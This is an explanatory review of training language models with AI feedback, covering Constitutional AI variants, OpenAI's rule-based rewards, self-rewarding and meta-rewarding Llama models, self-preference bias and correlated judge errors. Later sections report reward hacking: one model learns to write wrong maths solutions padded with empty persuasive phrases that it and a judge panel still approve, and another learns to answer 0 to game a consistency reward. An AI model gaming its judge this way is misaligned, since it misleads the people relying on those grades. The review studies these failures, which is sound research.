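A revised version of Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) that covers the later Gemini Advanced describes a recipe "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI. Google listed about 20 types of harm and collected prompts likely to produce them. A language model then revised answers and chose between candidates, using variants of Google's content policies as constitutions. On elections, for example, the policy was to stay neutral. Google used the results for supervised fine-tuning, alongside examples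 collected from people. For the reinforcement learning stage, the report describes RLHF with extra preference data about safety and does not mention an AI judge.

OpenAI went further in July 2024 and put written rules into the reward itself. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from the sort of instructions a company would write for human labellers. In a simplified example for requests that the model should refuse, a short apology and a statement of inability earn 7 points. Each fault, such as judgemental language, takes off a point, and any disallowed content reduces the score to 1.

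OpenAI broke such rules into small propositions, such as whether the answer contains an apology, and had a language model estimate how likely each was to be true. It then fitted a weight to each proposition and added the result to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the judge's estimate for proposition $i$, and the weight $w_i$ determines how much that estimate counts. Anthropic's judge chose which of two answers better fitted a broad principle, while OpenAI's judge answers narrow questions. Using narrow, weighted questions gives the developer more control and makes it easier to find which judgement went wrong.

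The Chinese company DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 that it used Constitutional AI. For open-ended questions whose answers a program could not check, it used the model's own votes as feedback. DeepSeek credited this with better results in subjective evaluations, but it did not publish the principles or measure how much the method contributed.

People could only guess at other uses of AI feedback. Some supposed that OpenAI had trained its reasoning model o1 partly on self-evaluation against long written instructions. This was plausible, but they inferred it from how such a model might be built. Contractors hired to label data may also have quietly used chatbots to do it, so a company could have been training on AI feedback without knowing it.

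In 2026, leading companies work from much longer documents. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026), by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes the Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with its own level of authority.

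## Does a model that grades itself improve or compound its errors?

AI feedback is appealing partly because it costs less. Bai and colleagues also hoped that AI systems could help people supervise models that exceed human ability at some tasks, an idea they called scaling supervision. They said this would work only if the supervising AI kept pace with the ability of the model it supervises and stayed aligned with what people intend. They also warned that AI supervision automates decisions further and may make them harder to understand.

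Having a model grade itself looks like a simple way to meet the first condition, since the judge might improve whenever the policy does. In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. In ordinary RLHF, the quality of the human labels limits the reward model, which stays frozen while the policy trains.

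### From M0 to M3

The starting model, M0, was Meta's pretrained Llama 2 70B. The researchers fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers that people had written for Open Assistant, an open collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of grading. The resulting model, M1, could answer questions and grade answers.

People had ranked the Open Assistant answers without scoring them, so the researchers used a fine-tuned model to write the scores and the reasons for them. They kept a grading example only if its scores agreed with the human ranking. Human judgement therefore influenced how the model graded before it began grading its own answers.

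M1 then helped make the data for the next round:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate Meta model, wrote new prompts.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 graded each answer out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.

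The researchers trained M1 with DPO on 3,964 of these pairs to produce M2. They then repeated the same steps with M2, using DPO on 6,942 new pairs to produce M3. During training, they had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare successive versions and used its judgments to decide when to stop.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
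| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

M3's win rate was higher than Claude 2's 17.2%. The rise in the judge's accuracy matters more than the win rate for scaling supervision, but most of that rise came from human data. A model fine-tuned only on the example answers matched human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the grading examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training then added three points. M3 did slightly worse than M2 on a stricter measure, how often an answer given full marks was also the one people ranked highest.

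The win rates are hard to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length and GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, did most of the evaluation. The researchers also rated answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred M3's answers 66% of the time and the supervised baseline's 18% of the time. This supports the win rates somewhat, although people also tend to favour longer answers.

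The model hardly improved at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues thought their method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge better. They called the results preliminary, expected the gains to level off, and had not tested safety.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a July 2024 follow-up from Meta and two universities, addressed both the length problem and the training of the judge. It added a third role for the model, a meta-judge that compares two of the model's own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The preferred and rejected judgements became DPO pairs for training the judge.

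To control length, the researchers stopped automatically choosing the top-scoring answer. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the preferred answer is the shortest one that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min}$$

The preferred answer is the shortest one scoring near the top, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring near the bottom. With scores running from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho=0.4$, any answer scoring 4.4 or more can be preferred, and any answer scoring 4.2 or less can be rejected.

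Four rounds of training with a meta-judge raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4%, while average response length rose only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so longer answers can't fully explain the gains from self-grading. However, the evaluator was still GPT-4.

The judge did less well. In the first round, the meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time. By the second round, it did so 98% of the time. This trained the judge to give high scores, and the average rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to tell answers apart. When two judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge picked the first one shown 88% of the time, up from 48%.

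The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. The final judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of answer pairs from the original model, barely above the original model's own 56.0%. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last. The policy got better while its judge developed a strong bias that only an outside check could have revealed.

### Self-preference

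A judge may also favour an answer because the judge wrote it. Early experiments probably exaggerated this problem. A judge that can't solve a question may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

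On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 34% of its vote, but it gave other models' wrong answers a larger share. Gemma 2 9B did show a real bias towards itself on everyday requests, favouring its own inferior answers by 23 points more than comparable answers from other models.

The newest evidence suggests the bias is still common. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding names is unlikely to fix it.

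In Yuan and colleagues' method, the same model writes both answers, so a general bias toward its own work wouldn't favor either one. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge. A judge that favors predictable text would tend to choose the more typical of its own answers.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for an extreme version of this, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its own answer. These guarantees don't carry over directly to a model grading with written criteria. Under the exact solution behind DPO with $\beta=1$, such a reward squares each answer's probability before rescaling. If one answer is twice as likely as another, it becomes four times as likely after one round and sixteen times after two. This helps if the typical answer is right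 but entrenches the error if it is wrong.

### Shared blind spots

A second opinion is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so having ten safeguards is no better than having one.

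A model that grades itself will probably tend to compound its errors, because a false belief that leads it to write a wrong answer will often lead it to approve that answer too.

Using a separate judge helps less if both models were built from the same pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues traced such differences to the pretrained models, and found them surprisingly durable when they trained reward models themselves.

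Random errors are less worrying. Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and *Voting with the Graph* (2025) points out that such cycles pull training in contradictory directions. But averaging several grades reduces this kind of noise.

### What happens with more training

Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of self-grading. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a third on models specialised in mathematics. Over the three rounds, the larger model's average accuracy on six tests went from 57.1% to 58.7%, then 58.5%, then 55.8%. Six questions on two small competition tests account for all of the last drop, so it is weak evidence of a collapse. The smaller model went from 51.9% at the start to 53.1% at the end. Self-rewarding seems to have had little effect on mathematical accuracy.

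Zhang and colleagues got better results when the model compared individual steps of a solution instead of scoring the whole solution. The larger model's score rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, although it had learned to judge steps from examples written by OpenAI's o1.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, produced a much clearer failure. They had a small model, Qwen3 4B, solve school maths problems and then judge whether its own answers were correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching an otherwise identical run that used the true answers.

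With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it still graded highly. These solutions were full of phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three other models as judges didn't prevent the collapse, since the model learned to write empty arguments that most of the panel accepted. Showing the judge the true answer on 1% of the prompts largely prevented it.

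Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can go wrong even more simply. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model was rewarded when its repeated attempts at a science question gave the same answer. It learned to answer 0 regardless of the question, sometimes after working out the correct answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also found that accuracy on new questions fell just as the self-assigned reward jumped. Such rewards often help for a while, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when they work as an open question.

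Repeated training on a model's own output doesn't always magnify its quirks. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then retrained them over many rounds. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. With DPO, they could grow reliably if each round continued from the previous model and always treated that model's answers as better than the original model's. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The experiments used no judge, so they tested the training loop and not the grading. Still, M2 and M3 each continued from the previous model, the riskier arrangement.

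The gains from self-rewarding may also shrink over time. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the preferred and rejected answers became more alike over successive rounds, which weakened the training signal for DPO.

A better judge helps. In experiments with small models, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that policies fooled better judges less thoroughly. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), training the judge alongside the policy delayed exploitation, but progress still levelled off at the limit of what the judge could verify. Adding a small amount of real data raised that limit.

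### Why self-grading might work at all

The early gains from these methods are still puzzling because the model receives no new information. If it can recognise a better answer, it is unclear why it didn't write that answer in the first place.

Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, suggests that models learn more about human values than they use when writing. Pretraining trains them to predict all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with right and wrong. Asking a model which of two answers is less harmful draws directly on what it has learned about values, and training on its choices then connects that knowledge to what it writes.

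Young represents each response as a list of numbers, taken from the model's internal activity. One direction in this space, $v^*$, measures true safety. Another, $w$, describes what the model tends to write, and a third, $v_c$, describes what it prefers when judging under a constitution. In Young's example there are only two numbers, the first for safety and the second for something unrelated:

$$v^*=(1,0),\qquad w=(0.1,\,0.995),\qquad v_c=(0.95,\,0.31)$$

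Training adds some of the judging direction to the writing direction:

$$w'=w+\lambda v_c,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305). One extra unit of safety now multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{1.05}$, or about 2.9, up from $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, before training. If the old and new directions are both scaled to length one, the safety component rises from 0.10 to 0.63. A bad constitution can make the model favour unsafe responses. For example, if it evokes the direction (−0.8, 0.6), the scaled safety component falls to −0.40.

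For a small amount of training, the improvement in safety is approximately

$$\lambda\,\langle \Sigma_w v_c,\; v^*\rangle$$

where $\Sigma_w$ describes how the model's own responses vary. If they vary equally in every direction, training helps whenever $v_c$ and $v^*$ point even slightly the same way. That is a surprisingly weak condition, and it fits Google's finding that a fairly inaccurate judge could still improve a policy.

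Young also derives a ceiling. Let $\rho$ now be the correlation between true safety and the part of it that the model's internal activity captures, and let $\sigma_S$ be the spread of true safety among responses. Choosing the safer of two responses with perfect knowledge gains $\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, about 0.56 of the spread. A judge limited to what the model has encoded gains at most $\rho$ times as much, so it falls short by at least

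$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

At $\rho=0.8$, the judge misses a fifth of the possible gain, and more labels from the same judge won't recover it.

Young's argument assumes that safety, writing and judging are linear in the model's internal activity, and that there is a single true direction for safety. Young also assumes that a constitution evokes a particular direction, and ran no new experiments. The Google figures cited to show that alignment suffers with smaller judges are weaker evidence than Young suggests, because they measure how well the labels matched people's, not how well the trained policies did.

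*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) provides better support for the basic idea. The study used an algorithm that searches, without any human labels, for moral labels that are consistent and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. These labels matched crowdworkers' everyday moral judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. One of those models had done little better than chance when asked directly. The method was much weaker on utilitarian questions, where two of the smaller models reached only 60%. The study also tested only judgement, and didn't show that training on the labels would change how a model behaves in conversation.

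Young discusses repeated rounds only briefly. If the constitution keeps evoking the same direction, the writing direction converges on it and safety improves up to the ceiling. In the example, after ten rounds with $\lambda=1$, the writing direction is (9.6, 4.1), and its safety component, scaled as before, has reached 0.92. But one extra unit of the unrelated quality now multiplies a response's odds by about 60, up from 2.7 at the start, because each round added the judge's small positive weight on it. If that quality were length, answers would become much longer as they became safer.

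Young also raises the possibility that training changes the direction the constitution evokes. If it does, the condition for improvement has to hold again in every round, and a judge that meets it at first may not keep meeting it. The judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did change quickly.
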